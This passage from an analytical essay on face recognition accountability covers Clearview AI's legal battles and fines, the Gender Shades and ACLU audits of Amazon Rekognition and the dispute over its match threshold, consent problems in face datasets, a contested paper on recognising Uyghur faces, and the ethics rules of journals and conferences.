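Google, YouTube, Facebook and Venmo sent Clearview cease-and-desist letters in February 2020, saying that scraping broke their rules. Hill told EFF that, as far as she knew, Clearview had not changed its practices and the platforms had not sued. The platforms were in a stronger position than the people in the photographs because they had written terms, large legal departments and technical control of their sites. They had also encouraged or required users to make profile pictures public.

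Ton-That replied that the company had a right to public information under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. Clearview compared itself to Google, since both search public web pages. It hired Floyd Abrams, a well-known free speech lawyer, who argued that thousands of people could lawfully look through the photographs for a match, and that Clearview just did the same thing faster.

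The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The 2008 law requires companies to get consent before they use someone's *faceprint*, a legal term that covers an embedding of the face, and allows damages of up to $5,000 per violation. According to The New York Times (2021), the ACLU argued that making a faceprint is conduct, not speech, and did not object to the scraping. The judge accepted a similar distinction, under which Clearview could collect the pictures and have people look through them but could not compute faceprints without consent. This distinction answers Abrams's comparison well, because the threat to privacy comes from the ability to search billions of faces in seconds.

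In a May 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies and individuals nationwide. It also agreed to stop selling access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Police elsewhere could still use it, so the settlement protected people from businesses and stalkers more than from wrongful suspicion.

A separate class action sought money for the people in the database. Clearview could not afford the possible damages, so in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at an earlier valuation. Attorneys general from more than 20 states had objected. The settlement did not require Clearview to change its practices, and class members would receive more if its business grew.

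Some states let residents ask a company to delete their data. Hill found that fewer than a thousand of California's nearly 40 million residents had asked Clearview to do so over two years. That is unsurprising, since the right is useful only to people who have heard of the company and suspect that it has their photograph.

### European fines and the ban on scraping

Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia concluded that Clearview had broken their privacy laws. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority added €30.5 million in 2024. In September 2023 Hill told Hendrix that Clearview had paid none of the European fines. It had stopped doing business in Europe, where police forces had tried the software, but Europeans' faces were still in the database. A regulator has little leverage over a company with no offices, customers or bank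 accounts in its territory. In June 2026 Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, called the case a test of whether Europe could enforce its data protection rules and judged that enforcement was going badly.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal overturned both decisions in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, because only law enforcement agencies outside the UK used the service. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British law could apply after all and sent the case back. British data protection law covers a foreign company if its work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. In October 2026 Clearview was arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial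 recognition as monitoring*). The order is therefore a greater threat to Clearview than the fine, particularly as the company probably cannot reliably tell which of its faces belong to people in Britain.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty falls on whoever builds, sells or uses such a system, and the people in the photographs do not each have to complain. The ban should deter European copycats and police forces. But the Act mainly covers systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose results are used there, so it probably does not reach an American company that scrapes Europeans' pictures and sells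 searches only to American police.

### Growth and the remaining responsibility

Clearview has kept growing despite these cases. Its database had 3 billion images in early 2020, 30 billion by 2023, and 60 billion faces in 2026, according to Vlačihová's headline for the last figure. AIM Research reports that Ton-That had left the company by April 2025. Pipitone found in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that police at Nashville's airport had been customers for more than six years. Cushing and Masnick list US Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the agencies that pay for Clearview. In September 2026 the Bureau of Indian Affairs announced that it wanted to buy six accounts for missing-person investigations without inviting competing bids. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the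 bureau had already been using the software for months.

Clearview's product may soon do more than find photographs. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes an experimental tool that follows a face search with automated research into the person's background and associates. The tool can suggest addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts, according to *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina). If the face match is wrong, the tool could compile a detailed file on the wrong person, and the detail might make the match look more convincing.

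Hill said in her talk that everyone in the long chain of face recognition researchers "assumed that someone else in the chain" would deal with the social consequences. This is her summary of many interviews, and it fits FaceNet, which does not mention harm, better than the other cases. Google's management had considered the danger and controlled what the company sold, but let its researchers publish. Amos and his colleagues controlled the licence, named the harm in a notice and left users to prevent it.

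Clearview is different because it controlled the gallery, the algorithm and every account, and could see individual searches. It left officers to judge whether a match was right, without an independent test to rely on. David Scalzo, whose firm invested in Clearview, left the question of legality to legislators. "Laws have to determine what's legal, but you can't ban technology," he told the New York Times in 2020. At the time, the United States had no federal law on the use of face recognition, and Clearview was about to argue in court that the Constitution protected it from an Illinois law.

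## Amazon Rekognition: outside audits and the dispute over the match threshold

Amazon launched Rekognition, an image analysis service, in 2016 and let almost anyone open an account. Customers upload their own photographs and choose their own settings, whereas Clearview supplies its own gallery. Because access was open, outsiders could test the software without asking Amazon. Two groups did so in 2018, and Amazon told both that they had used it wrongly.

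### The faces that benchmarks left out

One of the groups took its method from an audit of other companies. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that labels a face as male or female. They first examined two existing test sets. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one, released by NIST in 2015, and 86.2% of the other. In the NIST set, 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a program could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95%.

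Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations had very dark or very light skin. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The auditors counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. In spring 2017 the programs mislabelled these shares of each group:

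| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Two of the products had error rates for darker-skinned women that were not very far from the 50% expected from random guessing. These women made up 21% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A buyer who saw only Microsoft's overall accuracy of 93.7% could not have known this, and the companies' documentation did not report even an overall score on a gender benchmark.

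The African portraits were generally of poorer quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman there correctly, but mislabelled 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

### What changed after publication

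The auditors sent the companies the paper in December 2017, about two months before its public release. All three issued new versions, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos, a small American vendor, mislabelled 22.5%, but neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

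The companies named in the first audit did better than Amazon and had fixed much of the problem within months, which suggests that they had not made it a priority before. But this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody knows how Amazon would have scored in 2017, and a company could have tuned its software to pictures of politicians, since the paper explained how to rebuild the test set.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a replica of the test, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Leaving out less confident answers can make the same product look much more accurate.

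### Twenty-eight members of Congress

The other group was the ACLU, which tested whether Rekognition could identify people. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the ACLU's Northern California branch built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for each of the 535 members of Congress. The ACLU used Amazon's default settings, and the test cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, including the civil rights leader John Lewis, to other people who had been arrested.

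The software made roughly two false matches per million in about 13.4 million comparisons, but about 5% of the searches produced a false match. Members of Congress also have much clearer photographs than most suspects.

Snow also reports that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. If every member had been equally likely to be falsely matched, a gap this large would have arisen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The software could have caused the gap, but so could the gallery, because a gallery with a high share of Black people will produce more false matches for Black politicians even if the error rate is the same for every group.

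Amazon objected to the match threshold used in the test. Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score out of 100 and by default reports a match at 80. A spokesperson told reporters that 80% was fine for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but that Amazon advised police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Matt Wood, a senior manager at Amazon's cloud business, recommended 99% for law enforcement in a blog post (Wood 2018, extracted as *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*). Amazon reran the test with a larger gallery and reported no false matches.

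### What a higher threshold costs

Amazon's result is plausible, but it leaves out the true matches that the software misses at a 99% threshold. Suppose a police department runs 1,000 searches, and 600 of the people it is looking for are in its gallery. With a low threshold, the software might find 570 of them and report a wrong person in 190 of the other 400 searches. The ACLU's result implies about that rate of false matches for a gallery of 300,000, if the comparisons are independent. With a high threshold, the software might find only 480 people but report a wrong person in just 4 searches. The share of reported matches that are correct rises from 75% to 99%, but the number of people missed rises from 30 to 120.

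Police who want leads in a murder case may prefer the low threshold because it returns more candidates, but it also makes a false match more likely for someone who resembles the murderer. The chance that a match is right depends on the size of the gallery and on how likely the person sought is to be in it, so a detective cannot read the score as that chance.

### What the sheriff's office did

The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon was the first police agency known to use Rekognition. It began searching more than 300,000 mugshots in late 2017, and paid $700 at the start and then about $7 a month. Chris Adzima, a programmer at the office, built the website that deputies used. *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a 2019 Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, says he removed the similarity scores and made the system return five faces for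 every search because deputies who got no results wondered whether they had done something wrong. A search for someone who had never been booked into the county jail therefore returned five wrong faces, with no sign of how poor the resemblance was.

In January 2019 the office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." It said that it treated the results as leads and did not let investigators act on them alone, which is a safeguard. The office also had a practical reason to ignore Amazon's advice to use a 99% threshold, since one of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03 that deputies would have missed at that setting.

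But human review is only a safeguard if the reviewers understand what they are judging. Deputies received a printed policy and a short slide presentation by email. One slide illustrated the risk of false matches with a case in which the system had matched O.J. Simpson to a white man with a beard. Deputies could also search with an artist's sketch. Amazon said this was within its rules and that it expected reviewers to "pay close attention to the confidence" of such matches. Adzima's website did not show deputies the confidence score, however, so a match scored at 96 looked the same as one scored at 40.

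### Who was responsible for the setting

Amazon had chosen the default match threshold and knew how the scores behaved across large collections of faces. The sheriff's office controlled the setting deputies used and knew the quality of its own photographs. Neither had measured how often the system matched the wrong person in Washington County.

Amazon's advice also changed repeatedly, which would have made it hard for police departments to follow. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, lists the changes in *Examining Amazon’s Shifting Story on Facial Recognition Accuracy* (2019). Before the ACLU's test, Amazon had published an example of police use with the threshold at 85%. It then recommended 95% and 99% on the same day. After Gizmodo's report, Wood defended the sheriff's office by saying that people reviewed every lead. About a week later, Amazon issued guidelines in which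 it again recommended 99%.

Amazon could have enforced its recommended 99% threshold. Every search ran on its servers, so it could have set a minimum for police accounts or raised the default for face searches above 80%, but it did neither. The company declined to tell Gizmodo whether it tracked the thresholds customers used, and said that police who ignored the 99% recommendation were not using the product irresponsibly. Amazon could therefore dismiss the ACLU's result because of the threshold used in the test, while letting police use the same threshold or a lower one.

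Amazon could not plead ignorance, because its account managers had known about Adzima's work since 2017. One wrote to him, "You're AWS-famous now." By Thompson's standard, a vendor should expect some customers to leave a default unchanged or remove an inconvenient warning.

Wood wrote in January 2019 that Amazon had received no reports of police misusing Rekognition in more than two years. This is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because Washington County's deputies did not have to mention a face search in an arrest report. The Post's records request turned up only nine arrest reports that mentioned one, although officials credited the software with dozens of arrests. A person whom Rekognition had wrongly matched might never have known to complain.

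### Classifying a face and identifying a person

Amazon's second objection was to Raji and Buolamwini's audit. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood argued that labelling a face as male or female and matching it to a particular person are separate functions with different technology and training data, so errors in the first do not measure the accuracy of the second. ITIF (2019) similarly criticised press headlines for presenting a test of gender classification as evidence about face recognition.

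Amazon was right that classifying gender and matching faces are different tasks. A program can mistake a woman for a man and still correctly match two photographs of her. Raji and Buolamwini later warned that better gender classification does not show that a company's face recognition has improved. But poor results for darker-skinned women on one task are a good reason to check the other. More than 70 AI researchers signed an open letter that said Amazon had misrepresented both the audit and the state of the field, and urged the company to stop selling the software to police.

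Wood also cited Amazon's own tests. In a gender classification test on more than 12,000 images, the latest version of Rekognition had shown no significant difference between six ethnic groups. In a recognition test, Amazon had compared politicians' portraits with the million faces in MegaFace and found no false matches at a 99% threshold. Amazon was using MegaFace, which was released for non-commercial research, to defend a commercial product. The test may also have been easy, since false matches occur mostly between people who look alike, and MegaFace's Flickr photographs may include few people who look like Senegalese politicians.

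An independent test of recognition could have settled the question, but Amazon did not take part in NIST's demographic study later in 2019. It blamed its cloud system, although a NIST official told the Post that other companies with similar systems had participated in the agency's tests.

### Diverse photographs without consent

The audits gave companies a reason to collect more varied faces. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. IBM took the photographs from the same Flickr collection as MegaFace and labelled the faces with estimates of age and sex, measures of skin colour, and distances between features such as the eyes and nose. In March NBC News reported that IBM had not told the photographers or the people in their pictures that it was using the images.

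IBM was trying to fix a harm to people whom face recognition misidentifies, but it intruded on people who had shared family photographs by using their pictures without asking for consent. Despite its good intentions, a dataset for measuring bias may record more about each person than one for training, because researchers need to know who belongs to which group to check whether software treats groups equally. Buolamwini and Gebru did not ask for consent either, but they used official portraits of 1,270 politicians, which was much less intrusive than using a million private snapshots.

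The Illinois biometric law restricts measurements of a face. Tim Janecyk, an Illinois photographer whose pictures were in the dataset, sued IBM in January 2020, and that September a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Janecyk and another Illinois resident, Steven Vance, also sued Amazon, Microsoft and Google for obtaining the data. Microsoft argued that a contractor and an intern had downloaded it and found it unsuitable for their research. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Amazon and Microsoft because the conduct at issue had not taken place primarily in Illinois. The ruling did not decide whether using the faces was acceptable, and a company in another state could read it as a sign that downloading such a dataset carried little risk.

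In November 2025 Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark in *Nature*, showing that testers can get people's consent before using their photographs. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid the participants, told them how researchers would use the pictures and let them withdraw later. Participants described their own ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from a face. The benchmark covers several tasks, including detecting faces and verifying identity. In one analysis, the team traced lower accuracy for people who use "she/her" pronouns to their greater variety of hairstyles, which is more useful for a developer to know than an error rate alone.

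Sony's benchmark makes it hard for a company to claim that testing for bias requires taking strangers' photographs without their consent. It is still limited by its size. With one photograph each, its 1,981 people form just under two million pairs of different people, barely enough to detect a false match rate of one in a million, and a group of 200 people forms only 19,900 pairs. The benchmark is also meant only for evaluating systems, so a developer can still train a model on photographs of millions of people who did not agree to take part, then test it on Sony's volunteers.

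### Whether police should use an accurate system

Some critics object that accuracy is the wrong thing to argue about, and better test data cannot answer that objection. Buolamwini herself made this point in a letter to Amazon in June 2018, before she had published any results on its software. Even if the products were "completely flawless", she wrote in the letter, which FedScoop quoted, the potential for abuse of marginalised communities would not be reduced. For example, the Russian police who arrested Nikolay Glukhin in the Moscow metro had identified him correctly. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, warned in written testimony to the House Oversight Committee that weak standards could become "checkbox certification", which would let vendors call a system fair without considering its use.

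A campaign based on error rates loses much of its force once the errors fall. But the audits probably influenced the debate about use more than a purely moral argument would have. Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and the ACLU used its Congress test to call for a moratorium rather than a better threshold.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft pulled back in June 2020, during the protests after a police officer's murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition's face recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until Congress passed a law governing it. The timing suggests that the protests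 mattered more than any new evidence about accuracy, since the audits were by then one to two years old.

Each promise left room for other government work:

- **IBM** won a contract with the British Home Office for a system that matches faces as well as fingerprints, The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported in August 2023. IBM said that the system was not for mass surveillance and was consistent with its promise.
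- **Amazon** extended its pause in May 2021 until further notice. The pause covers police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the pause.
- **Microsoft** kept its ban on sales to US police and in 2022 began requiring other customers to apply for access to its face recognition. It also withdrew the features that guess a person's gender, age or emotional state, so it stopped selling the function that Gender Shades had tested.

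These voluntary policies do not bind the specialist vendors that police can use instead. Clearview kept expanding after Amazon and Microsoft withdrew. The withdrawals still mattered, because Amazon had made face recognition cheap enough for a county sheriff to try without a formal purchase.

Amazon and Microsoft both wanted Congress to set the rules. In July 2018, Wood suggested that the government could specify the confidence level police must use. By then, members of Congress had begun asking Amazon for the information they would need to regulate the technology. They wrote again that November, saying the company had "failed to provide sufficient answers".

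## Papers that classify faces by ethnicity: authors, ethics boards and publishers

Auditors of Rekognition treated its errors as the harm. When software classifies faces by ethnicity, a correct result can do more damage than an error, because police can use it to single out a minority. University researchers have published research on such software since at least 2010, and ethics boards, reviewers and editors could all have questioned it before publication.

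### How the Uyghur paper worked

In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the parts of the face that best distinguish Uyghurs, Tibetans and ethnic Koreans, three of China's minorities. They used more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China, 100 from each group. Four of the five authors worked in China, and the fifth, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia.

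Their software found landmarks on each face and measured the line between every pair (70 landmarks would give 2,415 lines). It kept the lengths that gave the most information about ethnicity and repeated the least information from one another. The researchers used these lengths to draw three T-shaped regions of the face. To classify a new face, the program described it as a mixture of faces it already had and chose the group that fitted best. The most useful region, which covers the eyes, nose and mouth, gave the right group 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The regions worked badly for telling individuals apart.

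The dataset had no Han Chinese, who make up most of China's population, so the results do not show that the program could pick out a Uyghur in a mostly Han crowd. Other papers came closer to what police would need. Coda Story, a news site, describes one from a 2016 Chinese biometrics conference that separated Uyghur faces from Han ones. Another, from Xinjiang University in 2017, announced a database of photographs of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh volunteers in different poses and lighting.

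Wang and colleagues suggested that their findings might help anthropologists. They also saw "great application potential" for face recognition at borders and in public security, Needham of Reuters reported. The Chinese government funded the study. Human rights groups believe China has detained more than a million Uyghurs, according to the BBC's *Australia's Curtin University wants 'unethical' AI study retracted*. China denies mistreating them.

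### Wiley's answers to the complaints

The paper attracted little attention until May 2019, when Os Keyes, one of the researchers who had criticised NIST's datasets, posted its abstract on Twitter. Witold Pedrycz, editor-in-chief of the Wiley journal that had published it, replied that it had passed a "stringent editorial process". He acknowledged that people might use face recognition maliciously and said that the editors and Wiley did not support such uses.

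That year, Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, began pressing Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley answered in November that the article was "about a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that the field gains from "expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, includes the reply in its report *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*.

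The argument about white subjects draws on the case for fairer face recognition, but the paper's results undermine it. More varied photographs can help a system recognise members of a minority as individuals, whereas the T-shaped regions could not identify individuals. Wiley's distinction between a technology and its applications is more reasonable, since a method can have many uses. But the authors had named public security as a use, and had shown only that the method could sort people into ethnic groups.

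In September 2020 Wiley issued an *Expression of Concern* (2020), a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Wiley was concerned because the authors said they had collected the photographs in 2014, but an article from 2010 had apparently used pictures from the same set. A figure also matched one in another paper. The notice did not cover consent or what police might do with the method.

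In August 2021 Curtin University concluded that Liu had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethics approval. Liu, who had refused to answer some questions, had by then resigned and taken a post at a Chinese university. Belot (2021) reports in *Curtin University lobbies for retraction of unethical AI study* that Curtin had repeatedly urged Wiley to retract the paper.

The authors had sent Wiley a consent form and an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University, and IPVM obtained both. The form was undated and unsigned, and did not tell students that the study would identify ethnicities. The letter was dated two months after the authors submitted the paper.

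Wiley nevertheless accepted the approval. It removed Liu's affiliation with Curtin in *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), a note with the same title as the paper, and wrote there that the authors had received ethics and consent approval from Dalian Minzu. In March 2024 it published *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), which added a 2012 master's thesis to the evidence about the dates. Wiley does not appear to have retracted the paper since.

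Curtin University said that Liu had done the research informally and without its knowledge, and it later introduced rules for informal research. But its online repository lists the paper and a 2017 paper by Liu and several of the same colleagues on the facial features of ethnic groups. It is unclear when the university added these entries. If it added them when the papers were published, someone at Curtin could have noticed the work before journalists did.

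Other publishers have retracted papers in similar circumstances. The engineering association IEEE withdrew a different study based on the Dalian photographs because the authors had deleted the database and did not say whether the students had consented. Springer Nature retracted two articles involving Uyghurs on ethics grounds in September 2021. Hashemi and Hall's paper on detecting "criminal tendency" from faces was retracted, and the only reason given in the notice is that they had not sought ethics approval. In *Ethics in editorship*, Veltman (2025) describes 18 papers on the genetics of vulnerable populations that a journal retracted after Moreau complained. Veltman sat on the journal's editorial board and admits that the board had noticed nothing.

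Editors can easily check whether a study lacked consent or ethics approval, and a retraction on that ground is much easier to defend than one based on a judgement about how a government will use the method. But a study with proper consent and approval could help police target a minority just as well.

### Uyghur detection in Chinese products

When the Wiley paper became controversial, police in China were already using software that labelled people as Uyghur. A 2019 New York Times investigation, summarised in The China Project's *'Automated racism'*, found that authorities in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had screened residents 500,000 times in a month to see whether they were Uyghurs. Even if the system wrongly flagged non-Uyghurs in only 1% of screenings, it would have produced about 5,000 false alerts. The correct alerts would have exposed people to police attention solely because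 of their ethnicity.

In 2018 Huawei and Megvii worked on a system that could determine the ethnicity of everyone in a crowd and flag Uyghurs, according to BioEdge's summary of a Washington Post report. Huawei confirmed that the document describing the system was authentic, but said the system was "simply a test" and had never been used in the real world. IPVM also lists Uyghur detection by the camera makers Dahua and Hikvision.

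There is no evidence that any of these companies used Wang and colleagues' method. Coda Story found no sign that Xinjiang's police or Chinese surveillance companies had applied the paper or the one from Xinjiang University. Copying is also unlikely in at least one case, because Huawei and Megvii were testing their system in the year Wang and colleagues' paper came out. IPVM found no products that detect Tibetans or Koreans, the other two groups in the study.

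The documented links are between institutions. The government that paid for the research also ran the police forces that bought the products, and academics and police attended the same conferences. In August 2018, China's largest academic biometrics conference met in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Staff of Xinjiang Police College co-wrote a conference paper on finding "extreme religion" in images, and three prominent researchers from the United States gave keynotes. Springer Nature published the proceedings.

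Companies outside China's universities also gained respectability from academic events. DeepGlint, a start-up that advertised Uyghur recognition to police, sponsored a face recognition contest at Imperial College London. The organiser told Coda Story that he hadn't known about this side of its business, and the college removed DeepGlint from the list of sponsors. A basic check would have found the function, because the company's Chinese website had advertised it.

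### Why ethics boards did not review public pictures

Wang and colleagues recruited students, who were clearly human subjects, but researchers who copy pictures from the web can often avoid ethics review. Under the US rules, a study involves human subjects if the researcher interacts with living people or obtains *private* information that identifies them. Downloading a video involves no interaction, and boards have generally treated public posts as not private. If a study meets neither condition, the board does not consider consent or risk.

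In 2013 a team led by Karl Ricanek at the University of North Carolina Wilmington published a database of more than a million frames from YouTube videos in which 38 transgender people had recorded their medical transitions. The team wanted to train face recognition to match people before and after hormone therapy. Ricanek said that terrorists might take hormones to get past border cameras. Vice's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years* states that nobody has ever done so.

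Keyes and Jeanie Austin investigated the project through a public-records request. The university's review board told Keyes in an email that it had not required an application because the images came from "a public social media website". Ricanek told Vice that he had written to everyone he could find and that nobody had refused. The emails the university released include no such messages, but they do include a complaint from a woman who had not been told, and a message in which a team member confirmed that participants had not given consent. Ricanek said older emails had been lost when the university changed computer systems, so it is unclear from the records whether he wrote to anyone.

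In 2017 he promised the woman that he would stop sharing the dataset, but the full videos stayed in his laboratory's Dropbox until 2021. His assistants had also given other researchers access, and one project had online workers label the images.

A person who posts a transition video can later delete it, perhaps because a new employer doesn't know their history. But a copy in a dataset remains, and software trained on it may link their old face to their new one. One woman told Ricanek that this was her "biggest nightmare". He said he had not thought of it at the time. Review boards exist to catch such oversights, and this risk would have been within the board's remit because exposure of the 38 people in the videos was a direct risk of the study rather than a distant effect of better face recognition.

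According to *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), people in computing usually treat an ethics board's statement that a study is exempt from formal review as equivalent to approval. A conference that rejects papers without ethics approval, as the virtual reality conference IEEE VR did for 2026, could therefore still accept a dataset whose risks no board had examined.

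### What researchers told Nature

Face recognition researchers themselves disagree about these practices. In 2020 the journal *Nature* surveyed 480 people who worked on face recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* and ID Tech Wire report these results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Using people's pictures in face recognition research | 40% wanted specific informed consent; nearly 20% would allow any photograph found online |
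| Research on vulnerable groups | 71% said it is or may be unethical; about 25% accepted it with consent |
| Research on sensitive traits such as ethnicity | About 15% opposed it entirely; more than 40% would require informed consent |
| Approval by an ethics board | Just under half would always require it; about 25% said it depends on the study |
| Real-time mass surveillance with face recognition | More than 40% wanted a ban |

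Far more respondents wanted ethics boards to approve research than trusted the boards to review it well. More than half wanted training in the ethics of face recognition, but only about a quarter of those who wanted it had received any.

The 480 respondents to *Nature*'s survey chose to take part, and people with strong views may have been keener to do so. The 40% figure could therefore be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample of that size, which is about 4 percentage points. Neither report gives a response rate. Two-thirds of respondents worked in Europe or North America, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion in China, where much of the disputed research took place. It does show that objections to datasets collected without consent were common within the field in 2020, but not how many of the objectors still used them.

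### Impact statements and conference rules

Peer reviewers see papers that ethics boards never had to consider. In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the "broader impact" of their work, including possible harm. Technically strong papers that reviewers flagged went to ethics advisers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic datasets.

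These conditions are the clearest evidence that the process changed what researchers did, but they affected very few of the conference's more than 9,000 submissions. The statement itself required little work from authors. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), for example, quotes the wording "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

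NeurIPS required a separate section for one year, then replaced it for 2021 with a checklist that also covers matters such as reproducibility, as *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) explains. That study and *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences* examined what authors had written, while *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020) surveyed researchers about the experience. Such evidence can show whether authors are able to name a harm, but learning whether the rule led anyone to drop a project or withhold a dataset would require following researchers' decisions before submission.

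A reviewer can check whether a dataset has been withdrawn in a few minutes, and doing so requires much less foresight than predicting harm. NeurIPS reviewers have objected to papers that used DukeMTMC. Kellenberger's *About Datasets* generally advises authors against using DukeMTMC-reID or MS-Celeb-1M, but allows an exception if a fair comparison is otherwise impossible and they justify the use in detail. This exception could be a large loophole, because researchers kept using these datasets mainly to compare their results with older ones.

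The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's main conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly" encouraged authors to discuss negative effects. For 2025, it expected authors to collect and use personal data carefully, but only encouraged them to discuss a dataset's licence. In its 2026 submission policies, CVPR warned that breaking rules such as the eight-page limit could lead to rejection, then "urged" authors to consult the ethics guidelines. It advised reviewers to count ethical data use and discussion of societal impact in a paper's favour. It was stricter with reviewers who missed deadlines, whose own papers could be rejected unread.

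The European Conference on Computer Vision makes a dataset's creators responsible for obtaining ethics approval. For 2026, it encouraged people who use an existing dataset to check whether its subjects had consented, but did not require them to. This policy spares thousands of authors from repeating the same investigation. It works badly for older datasets, whose creators may never have asked for consent and have no reason to investigate now. The conference could check the most popular datasets once and publish a list.

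### Joseph Redmon and the case against restricting papers

Joseph Redmon developed the object detector YOLO at the University of Washington. YOLO finds and labels the objects in a picture in a single pass through a network, which makes it fast enough for live video. In February 2020, during a Twitter discussion about the new NeurIPS requirement, Redmon wrote that he had stopped doing computer vision research. He said he had enjoyed the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy.

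Other researchers released YOLOv4 two months after Redmon left the field, and his published code remained available to everyone, including the armed forces. His decision therefore had little visible effect on the technology. On Thompson's view it was still not pointless, because people are not excused for doing work just because someone else would have done it. But one researcher's refusal is a poor way to protect the public when others can quickly continue the work.

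Many scientists would object to stronger controls on publication. Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher at Michigan State University who had been on the Urumqi conference's advisory board, told *Nature* that bad actions should not "curtail scientific exchange". Reviewers understand algorithms but usually can't predict who will be using one in ten years, or for what. A reviewer who had blocked FaceNet would also have blocked a better way to sort family photographs. A ban on research into ethnicity could prevent audits such as NIST's demographic study. Secrecy also has drawbacks, as it did with Bledsoe's unpublished reports.

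Another risk of Moreau's proposal to "block certain types of research from China" is that editors might judge papers by their authors' nationality, although Western agencies have also paid for surveillance research. A rule based on the task and the people studied would be fairer and would cover the Wilmington database too.

The objection about distant uses hardly applies to Wang and colleagues, though it is persuasive for general methods like FaceNet. They chose which groups to study, and their program was good only at telling those groups apart. Human Rights Watch had warned about biometric surveillance in Xinjiang in the months before the Urumqi conference, so the authors, reviewers and editors could have learned of the danger around the time of publication without having to predict a new kind of abuse. In 2019 Pedrycz acknowledged possible malicious uses but said only that the journal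 did not support them, which left the matter to the police and companies that might adopt the method.

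## Wrongful arrests: software vendors, police analysts and detectives

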